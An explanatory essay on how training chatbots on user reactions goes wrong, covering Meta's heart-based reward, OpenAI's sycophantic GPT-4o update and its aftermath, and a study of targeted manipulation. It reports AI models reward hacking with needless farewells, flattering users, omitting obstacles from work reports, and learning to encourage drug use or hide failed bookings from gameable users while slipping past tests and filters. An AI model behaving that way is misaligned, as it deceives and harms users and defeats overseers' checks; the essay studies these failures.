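Users often send a heart to end a chat. In Meta's training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart, and the chatbot learned to say goodbye. This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward score without the improvement the score was meant to measure.

The aggressive version gave answers containing "bye" about four times as often as the baseline. When a user typed gibberish, it wished them a fantastic rest of their day, and it said goodbye again after more gibberish. A chatbot trained on hearts responded to one user's greeting by saying that it had been nice chatting. Both of these versions ended their answers with a follow-up question about half as often as the baseline.

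Farewells probably explain only a small part of the extra hearts. If the added farewells received hearts at twice the average rate, they would raise the total by about 2%, but it rose by 28%. A change in tone more likely explains most of the gain. Answers became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks, while their length hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

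Some of the increase may also come from Meta measuring hearts per message. If people leave one heart at the end of a conversation, shortening the conversation from ten messages to eight raises the rate from 10% to 12.5%, a gain of a quarter. A chatbot could raise its rate this way by asking fewer questions and saying goodbye sooner.

*When Both Sides Adapt* (2026), a paper on testing interactive chatbots, describes a related problem in which a chatbot can raise its average score in an A/B test by suggesting easier follow-up tasks, or by answering in a way that discourages users from trying difficult ones. Suppose users approve 90% of answers to easy questions and 50% of answers to hard ones. If the share of easy questions rises from half to three-quarters, approval rises from 70% to 80% even though the chatbot's answers have not improved.

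#### Refusals and facts

The Love classifier sometimes penalized valid refusals because users rarely react to a refusal with a heart. Han and colleagues tried to filter these cases out of the training data, but this had little effect. They relied on the safety reward instead, which limits the problem as long as the other rewards don't dilute its influence.

Users' praise can have a similar bias. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied written feedback such as "Great job!" in two large collections of real chats. Prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. In some of the chats the researchers read, users praised the model for going along with improper requests, sometimes to encourage it to do more. The researchers also found that training a model to favor praised answers and avoid criticized ones could make it worse. They didn't study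 thumbs ratings, but a user who gets a chatbot to break its rules could just as easily press thumbs-up.

The classifier was also poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones. Users in the training data did often give hearts to factual answers they seemed to believe were correct, but most couldn't check those answers any better than the classifier could. Han and colleagues concluded that the Love reward was probably useful only for improving tone or style.

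That conclusion is fair, and it limits what the 28% increase can show. The paper suggests that future training count the Love reward only when an answer also gets a high helpfulness score. This would probably stop many of the needless goodbyes, provided that they lower the helpfulness score.

### How well the score predicts

Meta's best argument for the Love score is that it predicts what users will do. Han and colleagues took ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none trained directly to earn Love reactions, and calculated each one's average score on the same 10,000 prompts. The scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in Love reactions that Meta had measured in live tests. With only ten versions, the true correlation could plausibly be as low as 0.8, which would still be impressive. Meta could use the score to reject a version that users would like less before anyone used it.

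The score also predicted reasonably well how much live hearts would increase for the versions trained on it. The score rose by about 18% for the moderate version and 33% for the aggressive one, while live hearts rose by 9.7% and 28%. The margins of error are wide enough to cover the difference.

This evidence shows that the classifier is good at predicting hearts, but not that hearts go to better answers, because both the prediction and the result are measured in hearts. Even a perfect classifier would score an appealing wrong answer above a dull correct one whenever users preferred the wrong one. In Meta's test, the score correctly predicted more hearts for the version that annotators would have found least helpful.

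Retention, the share of users who come back, at least provides a second measure. But Meta found the link between hearts and retention by observing users, not by running an experiment. People who already like chatbots may both send more hearts and return more often, regardless of the answers they get. Returning also doesn't prove that a chatbot helped. In the experiments on personal conflicts, people said they were more likely to return to the sycophantic chatbot, which had also made them less willing to apologize.

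In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) show how retention and quality could diverge. They work on Ash, a mental health chatbot, and trained a model to predict 39 kinds of user behavior, from agreeing with the chatbot to coming back within days. In simulated conversations, they used different combinations of these predictions to choose among the chatbot's possible answers.

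When Zhu and colleagues chose answers only to increase agreement and reduce disagreement, simulated users agreed 7.3 percentage points more often. Their predicted chance of returning rose by 1 point, at least as much as when the researchers selected for returning itself, so a company looking only at retention would have counted this as a success. But users' messages also became nearly three words shorter. The messages showed fewer signs of distress, which the researchers attribute to people disclosing less, not feeling better.

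Zhu and colleagues got better results by combining 26 behaviors, and in a live test, more users returned to a chatbot trained this way. Most of their evidence on training with a single signal comes from simulated users, who may not react as real patients would.

Han and colleagues recommend using the Love score alongside separate checks of helpfulness, factual accuracy, instruction following and safety. They don't claim that hearts measure true satisfaction. Used this way, the score can be a useful forecast of how users will react, but the other checks are needed to determine whether the answers are good.

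### Why another Meta team used thumbs only for ranking

Nie and colleagues instead wanted people to make more use of the AI characters that they create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Between early 2024 and spring 2025, they went through 15 versions of the models behind these characters. The main reward came from a preference model trained on annotators' comparisons of answers.

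They also trained classifiers to predict five things a user might do: continue the conversation within ten minutes, react with a heart, react with a thumbs-up, react with a thumbs-down, or write a comment. Only the predictions of continuing and of thumbs-ups proved reliable enough to keep. In a small study, both largely agreed with the annotator-based reward about which versions were better. But Nie and colleagues decided that such classifiers were unsuitable as direct rewards in reinforcement learning, because of four biases:

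- Delayed feedback: users often skip the thumbs-up when the chatbot asks a clarifying question and give it to the final answer. The classifier therefore favors long answers over useful questions.
- Ending bias: users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks, flattery and good wishes are common. The classifier learns to reward these.
- Uneven ratios: the balance of positive and negative labels differs greatly between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation. The classifier can make good predictions by recognizing the topic without judging the answer.
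- Confounding context: the classifier gives too much weight to how satisfied the user seemed earlier in the conversation, and too little to the latest answer.

The ending bias matches what Han and colleagues saw with hearts, so the goodbyes are unlikely to be specific to one emoji. For the other three biases, the paper gives observations but few measurements, so it is hard to tell how large they are.

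The team kept the thumbs predictions for choosing training examples. For each prompt, a model writes several answers, and the team ranks them using several reward scores, one of which is the thumbs score. If the best answer scores above a threshold, the team adds it to a set of examples that the next chatbot learns to imitate.

Ranking candidate replies avoids some of the biases. All the candidates answer the same prompt after the same conversation, so a classifier that has only learned to recognize romantic role-play or a happy user will score them about the same, and can't help choose the best one. The bias toward long answers and warm endings remains, because candidates can differ in both.

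Ranking also limits how much a flawed score can distort answers, because it only picks from answers a model would have written anyway, whereas reinforcement learning keeps changing what the model writes. Zhu and colleagues compared the two approaches using the same combined reward. With reinforcement learning, answers grew from 116 to 253 words without adding much content, and simulated users disengaged more often, although the reward was supposed to discourage that. They warn that a reward can be unsafe to optimize even if it is safe for selecting answers.

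This is only a difference of degree, though, because Han and colleagues also trained on the best of a few candidate answers, and their chatbot still learned to say goodbye. They repeated the selection thousands of times, using the updated model each time, and on real users' prompts they chose the best answer by its Love score alone. Ranking is safer when the team uses several scores and checks the model between rounds.

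Even a perfect reward wouldn't prevent every unwanted behavior. Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the text given to their reward model, so it couldn't reward them. The average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning. They think the chatbot was imitating emojis from earlier in the conversation, which would mean developers also have to clean up the prompts.

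### The failure of version 12

In November 2024, the same team released version 12, which its reward models had scored inaccurately. Nie and colleagues measure progress partly by win rate, the share of prompts for which a reward model scores the new version's answer higher than the old one's. Version 12 had the highest win rate of any version on traffic from real users (70.7%) but the lowest on internal traffic, meaning chats by staff and contractors (43.7%).

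The table compares these win rates with the results of week-long A/B tests. "Breadth" measures how regularly people used the characters, and "depth" how much they used them if they did so at all.

| Version | Win rate, user traffic | Win rate, internal traffic | Change in breadth | Change in depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 52.2% | 49.7% | −0.4% | +3.5% |
| 9 | 53.6% | 59.4% | +1.7% | +1.4% |
| 10 | 63.7% | 65.8% | +2.1% | +3.8% |
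| 11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| 12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | +0.1% | −2.9% |
| 13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +2.1% | +19.4% |
| 14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +8.8% | +11.2% |
| 15 | 55.7% | 50.3% | +0.4% | +5.0% |

Version 12 was the only one to reduce depth, and it left breadth practically unchanged. Nie and colleagues attribute this to overfitting: training had pushed the chatbot toward answers that were rare in the reward model's training data and that it scored too highly, and the reward reflected peculiarities of the user traffic in that data. The win rates in the table come from models trained on annotators' comparisons rather than on thumbs ratings, so the failure shows that even a reward based on careful paid judgments can become unreliable when a chatbot is optimized too strongly for it. This was one of the team's reasons for keeping the noisier thumbs predictions out of reinforcement learning.

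After version 12, the team decided that win rates should stay below 65%, and ideally around 60%. Nie and colleagues write that later versions kept to this limit and did well, but version 14 reached 68.1% on user traffic and had the largest gain in breadth of any version. Version 11, released before the team set the limit, had also exceeded 65% and done very well. Eight versions and one failure are weak evidence for any particular cutoff.

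The gap between the two win rates looks like a better warning sign, and the team also treats a large gap as one. It was 27 points for version 12, about 11 for version 14, and 6 or less for the others. The gap is more practical than a limit on any single score because a chatbot that has learned to exploit one reward model's mistakes is less likely to get inflated scores from another trained on different conversations.

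The paper's A/B tests also avoid the statistical problem in the Love study. Nie and colleagues first add up or average each person's activity over the week, then calculate the margin of error across people, so someone who sends 200 messages counts as one user. But breadth and depth measure only how much people use the characters, so a version that gave worse advice but kept people chatting longer would count as an improvement.

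## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o trained partly on users' thumbs ratings. Four days later, it began withdrawing the model because it flattered people. GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model, and about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of OpenAI's two posts explaining what had gone wrong.

The posts leave out much of what happened inside the company. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, fills in some of it. The newspaper interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of whom spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs.

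| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late March | OpenAI releases an update to GPT-4o that staff call GG |
| Thursday, April 24 | OpenAI starts releasing the next update, which staff call HH |
| Friday, April 25 | HH reaches all users, and CEO Sam Altman announces that it has "improved both intelligence and personality" |
| Sunday, April 27 | OpenAI decides to withdraw HH and, late that night, changes the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation |
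| Monday, April 28 | OpenAI starts restoring the previous version, which takes about 24 hours |
| Tuesday, April 29 | OpenAI publishes its first post |
| Friday, May 2 | OpenAI publishes a second, longer post |

### What users noticed

Users immediately complained that ChatGPT was praising them absurdly and calling them geniuses. One user tested it with a joke proposal for a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT answered that the idea had potential. Altman soon conceded that GPT-4o had become "too sycophantic and annoying", as Goldman (2025) reported in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*.

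In its second post, OpenAI said the model had also validated people's doubts, fueled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI linked this behavior to mental health risks and said that many more people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year before.

The harm HH did is hard to measure because it was live for less than a week. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to the hospital and three died. But the investigation describes harmful conversations throughout the spring and summer of 2025, so HH can account for at most a small part of them.

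### OpenAI's two explanations

In the first post, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. This led to answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". The company promised to revise how it collected feedback and give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. It mentioned thumbs ratings only as one of the signals it normally uses to teach its models how to behave, and said nothing about a new reward.

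In the second post, OpenAI explained that it trains its models on several rewards at once, which reflect whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow its Model Spec (a public document on how its models should behave), and whether users like them. The April update combined several changes that OpenAI had tested separately, including better use of user feedback, fresher data, and changes to memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations. One change was an additional reward based on thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs.

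OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each of these changes had looked beneficial on its own, but that combined they "may have played a part" in making the model sycophantic. The company believed that together they had weakened its primary reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It said that user feedback, which can favor agreeable answers, had "likely" amplified the shift. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so in general.

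OpenAI named thumbs ratings as a probable contributor, not the only cause. Hill and Valentino-DeVries are more definite. They report that OpenAI's teams examined what had gone into HH and "discovered the culprit", which was giving too much weight to exchanges users liked. Their account appeared half a year later and may rest on a fuller internal inquiry, but they don't describe any experiment that ruled out the other changes.

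Neither post contains the figures an outsider would need to check the explanation:

- the weight of the thumbs reward, or of any other reward
- what the primary reward measured and how OpenAI had trained it
- results from versions with one of the changes removed
- how many ratings OpenAI used, how many of them were thumbs-ups, and how large the update's lead was in the A/B test

Meta's experiment with hearts is therefore better evidence than the GPT-4o update that a reward based on users' reactions can change a chatbot's behavior, because Meta varied the weight of one reward and published the results. With GPT-4o, a similar problem probably got past the launch checks of a much more popular product.

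The two posts also leave some doubt about how new this use of thumbs ratings was. Simon Willison, a programmer with a widely read AI blog, was surprised that OpenAI had collected the ratings for a couple of years but apparently never used them this way. The posts are consistent with each other if OpenAI had previously used the ratings more indirectly, for example to find bad answers for annotators to correct. The company had already used ChatGPT feedback on false answers when it trained GPT-4's reward models.

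### How a new reward can weaken an old one

Training uses the combined score, so a reward can lose influence even if nobody changes how it scores answers. Suppose a user asks about that cafe, and the model can write a candid answer or a flattering one. In this invented example, the primary reward gives the candid answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.6. The user reward, which predicts thumbs ratings, gives them 0.3 and 0.9.

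If the user reward has a share *w* of the total weight and the primary reward has the rest, the combined scores are

$$\text{candid} = 0.8(1-w) + 0.3w = 0.8 - 0.5w$$

$$\text{flattering} = 0.6(1-w) + 0.9w = 0.6 + 0.3w$$

The two answers score the same when *w* is 0.25. The candid answer scores higher with 20% of the weight on the user reward (0.70 to 0.66), and the flattering answer scores higher with 30% (0.69 to 0.65). The candid answer still leads by 0.2 points on the primary reward, but the flattering answer leads by 0.6 on the user reward, so the user reward needs only a third as much weight as the primary reward to cancel that lead.

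The same arithmetic shows how two changes could each pass when tested separately but fail when combined. Suppose OpenAI also adds a third reward, unrelated to flattery, that gives both answers 0.5.

| Weights (primary / user / third reward) | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100% / 0% / 0% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 80% / 20% / 0% | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| 75% / 0% / 25% | 0.725 | 0.575 |
| 55% / 20% / 25% | 0.625 | 0.635 |

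If either new reward is added alone, the candid answer still scores higher. If both are added, the flattering answer scores higher, even though the third reward scores the two answers equally and the user reward still has a weight of 20%. This happens because the third reward takes weight away from the primary reward. The final margin is only 0.01, but over many steps of reinforcement learning, a small lead can train the model to flatter users regularly.

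OpenAI hasn't said that memory or fresher data acted like the third reward here. New data may instead have changed which prompts the model was trained on. Publishing the weights alone wouldn't settle the matter, because their effect depends on how widely each reward's scores vary. If the user reward scored the flattering answer 1.8 points higher instead of 0.6, a weight just above 10% would be enough to favor that answer.

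### Why OpenAI released it

OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem before launch. It ran automatic tests on fixed sets of prompts, covering areas such as math, coding and personality. Experienced staff also chatted with the model in sessions the company calls "vibe checks". Safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly checked for harm by malicious users and bad answers on high-stakes topics such as suicide. Finally, OpenAI ran its usual small A/B test, which included thumbs ratings among its measures.

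The model generally did well on the automatic tests, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work wasn't yet part of the launch process.

According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers made many versions of the update with slightly different recipes, and OpenAI kept the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety. Four employees said that in the A/B tests, users preferred the answers from a version called HH and were more likely to return to it daily.

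The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, objected. One member told the newspaper that HH had felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said that the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

This doesn't fit easily with OpenAI's second post, because a complaint about over-the-top validation is effectively a complaint about sycophancy. In the post, OpenAI says that some expert testers felt the model's behavior was "slightly off", but that they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on tests. It also acknowledges that staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". Perhaps the Slack channel was part of those discussions and not of the formal review.

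OpenAI chose the numbers over the testers' impressions and launched the update because of "the positive signals from the users who tried out the model". It later called this the wrong decision. Willison thought the company's biggest mistake in the episode was putting automated tests and A/B results ahead of the testers' vibe checks.

Once the testers were uneasy about the praise, OpenAI could have measured how often HH agreed with mistaken users, rather than choosing between the testers' impressions and the A/B results. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, and some experts told Hill and Valentino-DeVries they were astounded that OpenAI didn't have one. There was a reasonable case for trusting the A/B results over the testers' impressions alone, because the results reflected the reactions of real users. A few testers who dislike a model's tone may have unusual taste, and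 a company that stopped every update over a hunch would release very little.

#### The same signal in training and testing

OpenAI used user approval twice, first as a reward in training and then as evidence for the release. This made the A/B test a poor check for flattery. In the invented example, moving from the candid answer to the flattering one raises the user score from 0.3 to 0.9, which would count as a great improvement in a test based on thumbs ratings. OpenAI may have added to the effect by choosing the version that users liked best out of several.

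Flattery can also affect the A/B test's other main measure, how often people came back. An OpenAI spokesperson defended the measure to Hill and Valentino-DeVries by saying that people return to a useful product. That is surely true of many users, but when OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Frequent use is therefore not a reliable sign that someone is doing well. The study doesn't show that heavy use caused these outcomes, because lonely or troubled people may turn to a chatbot more often.

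#### Why the test group and the public reacted differently

It seems odd that users liked HH in the test and then complained about it within a day or two of the launch. Neither OpenAI nor the Times explains this, but there are at least three plausible reasons.

People in an A/B test usually see only their own conversations, so a single compliment may seem sincere. Someone who sees screenshots of ChatGPT calling dozens of strangers geniuses will recognize a pattern. After the release, users could compare responses and test the model with trick questions, such as the one about the cafe.

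A small minority can also complain loudly without affecting an average much. If one in 1,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users had hated the update, that would have been 500,000 people. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe those who complained as OpenAI's "most vocal users", who may be no more typical than people who click the thumbs buttons.

Third, people who clicked a thumb were saying whether they liked an answer, while people who complained publicly were saying what kind of chatbot OpenAI should offer. A person could enjoy the flattery and still object to it on reflection. OpenAI learned within two days of HH's full release, partly from user feedback, that the model had a problem, and complaints led to its withdrawal even though the clicks had favored releasing it. This episode therefore isn't a case against listening to users.

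### The version before HH

GPT-4o was sycophantic before HH. In March, Altman and other leaders were already getting strange emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. When Altman admitted that the model had become annoying, he blamed "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, the version OpenAI had just restored. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company kept GG to preserve that version's gains in math, science and coding.

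Reports differ on which version OpenAI restored. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says it was one from November 2024. GG, the version named by the Times, is more likely, because OpenAI's second post says that users got "the previous" version and the Times had sources inside OpenAI.

If so, the thumbs reward can't be the whole explanation. OpenAI described it as an addition in the April 25 update, but GG was sycophantic without it. Some other part of the training must have favored agreement too. The model that became Claude 2 was likewise sycophantic before its reinforcement learning began. The new reward probably strengthened an existing tendency enough to make it obvious.

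This also means that the rollback removed the worst behavior but left hundreds of millions of people with a milder form of it. OpenAI did adjust the system prompt of the version that stayed in use, but OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) notes that such instructions have a more limited effect than changes in training. (A system card is a document on a model's training and safety tests that a company publishes with the model.)

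Gretchen Krueger, who had worked on policy research at OpenAI, told the Times that training chatbots to keep people coming back was risky, and that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". In 2020 and 2021, OpenAI staff had argued about Replika, an app for creating AI companions that ran on the company's technology and on which some users had become dependent.

### What OpenAI changed

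In its second post, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results looked good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, add tests for sycophancy, improve its A/B tests, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. Outsiders can check some of these promises in later system cards, but the promise to block launches is much harder to check because companies seldom announce models they decide not to release.

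#### GPT-5

The clearest follow-up came with GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI scored the model's responses for sycophancy in conversations typical of real ChatGPT traffic and used the score as a reward in training. This added a reward that favors candid answers. Suppose it gives the candid answer about the cafe 1.0 and the flattering one 0.2. With weights of 50% for the primary reward, 30% for the user reward and 20% for the sycophancy reward, the candid answer scores 0.69 and the flattering one 0.61. Without the sycophancy reward, and with the other two weights in the same proportion, the flattering answer would score 0.71 and the candid one 0.61.

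The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy, where lower is better, on a fixed set of messages that could provoke a bad response. GPT-5's fast model scored 0.052 and its slower reasoning model scored 0.040. OpenAI also sampled responses at random from real traffic in early A/B tests of the fast model, and found sycophancy 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

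Measuring on real traffic is an improvement on the April tests. OpenAI's A/B tests could now detect sycophancy even in a model that users liked, and because the sample was random, the result didn't depend on who clicked. But the 69% drop is a preliminary figure without a starting level, so it could mean a fall from 10% of responses to about 3%, or from 1% to 0.3%. The drop was also measured against the GPT-4o of that summer, so it doesn't show how HH would have scored.

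A bigger problem is that OpenAI trained GPT-5 on a sycophancy score and then reported sycophancy scores as evidence of success. If the same kind of grader produced both, the scores may have improved partly because the model learned what the grader misses. Mowshowitz (2025) made a similar objection in *GPT-5s Are Alive*, arguing that a model trained this way learns to flatter people without their noticing, which is more dangerous in the long run. He still called the reduction a large improvement for the time being, because GPT-4o's flattery had been so blatant. The published scores don't show that GPT-5's flattery became subtler, but they couldn't rule it out either.

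OpenAI also still used user approval to train ChatGPT's new router, which decided which GPT-5 model should handle a message. The signals for this continuous training included how often users preferred a response, when they switched models, and measured correctness. A biased preference signal can do less damage here than in the training of GPT-4o, because the router only chooses between models and doesn't alter what they write.

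#### From sycophancy to emotional reliance

OpenAI's later tests focus more on people in distress. The company worked with over 170 mental health experts on an update to GPT-5 that it released on October 3, 2025. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the update reduced responses that fell short of the company's standards by 65% to 80%, and OpenAI added tests for mental health and emotional reliance.

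By May 2026, these tests had become simulated conversations in which an AI plays a difficult user and reacts to what the model writes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports that the new model performed about as well as its predecessor. It did slightly worse on emotional reliance, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. OpenAI therefore also checked real conversations during its online experiments and found no increase in undesirable responses. The company was now using online experiments to look for harm, whereas in April 2025 a good A/B result had settled the decision to release the update.

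The sections of that card on safety, health and factual errors contain no sycophancy score like the one for GPT-5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also has no section on sycophancy in its chapters on model safety, health, hallucinations and alignment. OpenAI may well test for sycophancy without publishing the result. Testing for emotional reliance isn't a substitute, because a model can avoid encouraging a lonely user to depend on it and still tell an entrepreneur that a hopeless cafe has potential.

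Both cards include tests built on cases that users flagged. For GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI took conversations in which users had reported factual errors and measured how often the new model made errors on the same prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the card for an October update, has a similar section. In these tests, the user's report only selects the prompt, and a separate grader with web access checks the facts, so the model can't score better by pleasing the user who complained.

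OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) covers the company's newest models. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) goes through it chapter by chapter and is mostly about cyberattacks, AI that improves AI, and models that are hard to monitor, but one finding he lists is related to sycophancy. The new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work. A user who doesn't hear about an obstacle will probably be happier with the report, at least until the work fails.

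There is little independent evidence on whether ChatGPT still flatters people. In September 2026, TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* contrasted users' complaints that the sycophancy was as bad as ever with a reporter's five tests, whose results didn't match those complaints. Five tests by one person can't settle the question. OpenAI still considers the question open enough to keep revising its rules. Mowshowitz (2026) discusses sycophancy, among other topics, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a review of that autumn's changes.

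### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and many users were distraught. In a Reddit post that received 10,000 upvotes, one user wrote that GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety, depression and some of the darkest periods of their life. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes the post and describes Altman as a bit surprised by the reaction. OpenAI agreed within days to bring the model back.

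OpenAI (2026) later said that some paying users had wanted more time to move their work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. It said their feedback "directly shaped" the next two models, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI also let users choose a tone, such as "Friendly", and adjust ChatGPT's warmth and enthusiasm.

Commercial pressure pushed in the same direction. OpenAI had spent months making its chatbot less eager to please when, in October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. According to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Turley wrote that the company was facing the greatest competitive pressure in its history and that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

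On February 13, 2026, OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good but kept it available to outside developers. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many users could still select it, and 0.1% of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users is still hundreds of thousands of people. More than 21,000 people signed a petition to save the model, and one woman told the BBC that she had cried over the "death" of her AI husband, Barry (Small, 2026). Others tried to build their own versions, according to *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

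These users were defending GPT-4o in general, not HH, which had been gone for months. OpenAI had publicly called the model sycophantic and the press had repeated it, so many of them presumably knew of the criticism and still wanted the model. Mistaken approval is a poor explanation for those users' support. Some may have wanted validation, but others missed its warmth or its help with creative work, and a warm chatbot doesn't have to agree with everything. OpenAI could not have learned which of these a user valued from a thumbs-up alone.

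## Exploitation by models and by raters

Users noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days because the model flattered nearly everyone. A chatbot that gave terrible advice to one user in fifty and treated the rest well would be much harder to detect. Most people would never see the bad answers, and the few who did might press thumbs-up. Averages can also hide a handful of users who rate answers dishonestly to change what the chatbot tells everyone else.

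### Learning whom to flatter

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training on users' ratings could produce such a chatbot. They simulated the users, because an experiment on real people would have been costly and ethically doubtful. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations for four kinds of conversation:

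- Therapy: a user describes a problem such as gambling or drinking and wants to give in to it.
- Booking: the chatbot tries to book a flight or a table, but gets an error message that the user can't see.
- Advice: a user wonders whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, for the first time.
- Politics: a user asks a question that gives away their own opinion.

The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model. In most conversations, another copy of the model simulated the user and rated the answers from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-ups and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-downs, and trained the chatbot on them with KTO. They repeated the process with the updated chatbot until the ratings stopped rising.

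At first, every simulated user rewarded bad behavior. Within a few rounds, a model that had been mostly harmless was encouraging drug use and theft, and telling users that failed bookings had gone through.

Not everyone would realistically reward such answers, so Williams and colleagues changed the therapy conversations to make only some users "gameable", meaning that harmful answers could win their approval. The rest preferred sound advice. They also gave the chatbot notes about each user, like those a memory feature might keep. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful behavior while treating the other 98% appropriately.

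In one test, the researchers described the same man twice. He had been off methamphetamine for three days and was struggling to stay awake at work. When the notes described him as overly dependent on the chatbot, it told him to take a small hit. When they described him as open to other ways of handling stress, it warned him against a relapse. (This version had trained with 10% gameable users.)

An invented example shows why training favors this. Suppose 2% of users are gameable and approve 90% of encouraging answers and 50% of honest ones, while everyone else approves 20% of encouraging answers and 70% of honest ones.

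| Chatbot's behavior | Approval rate |
|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 69.6% |
| Encouraging to everyone | 21.4% |
| Encouraging only to gameable users | 70.4% |

Flattering every user would sharply lower the approval rate, but flattering only the 2% who respond well to it raises the rate by 0.8 points. In an A/B test based only on aggregate thumbs ratings, one of the measures OpenAI uses, this would appear as a small improvement.

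A chatbot can learn to exploit gullible users without being told that they are gullible. In follow-up experiments where half the users were gameable, Williams and colleagues replaced the revealing character traits with a favorite color, red for gameable users and blue for the others. The chatbot learned the harmful behavior faster than before, perhaps because the word "gullible" had made its responses more cautious.

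When the notes and opening messages gave no clue at all, the chatbot had to work out from the conversation whom it was talking to, and it made more mistakes. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with others. In the invented example, if *q* is the chance that a user is gameable, encouragement earns more approval when

$$0.9q + 0.2(1-q) > 0.5q + 0.7(1-q)$$

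which is true when *q* is above about 56%. A chatbot trained this way would therefore harm some users it had merely misjudged.

### Why tests and filters fell short

Williams and colleagues ran their trained models through two standard tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language. The scores often barely changed, even for models trained entirely on gameable users. When only 2% of the users were gameable, the trained models scored the same as the original model. The sycophancy tests use quiz questions and requests for feedback on poems, arguments and math solutions, and the toxicity test uses unfinished sentences. None of these resembles a conversation with a dependent user who wants permission to gamble, so the tests never elicit the behavior.

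The researchers then tried two remedies. First, they mixed ordinary safety data into the training. This did little to reduce the harm, even when safety data made up 75% of the training data, but it improved the models' scores on the standard tests. A company that relied on those scores would have thought the problem was shrinking.

The second remedy was to have another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions tested worked best in every setting. In the therapy conversations, the filter removed most clearly harmful examples, but the chatbot still learned harmful behavior from the borderline ones that remained. In the booking conversations, the chatbot stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded but began talking users out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. The filter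 often missed this, although its instructions gave hiding an error from the user as an example of deception.

### From simulated users to real ones

These experiments show that a common training method can produce targeted manipulation without anyone intending it. Harmful behavior also increased in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so the result isn't limited to one model. But the experiments can't show how often this happens in real products. The booking tool always failed, and users who followed harmful advice tended to have a good experience afterward. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that both conditions are unrealistic.

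The ratings were also much better training data than a company gets. The simulated user scored every conversation, and the researchers selected those with the highest and lowest scores. Real users rate perhaps one answer in a hundred, and for many different reasons, which should make a rare group harder to learn about. But a popular chatbot has so many users that 2% of them could still leave many ratings.

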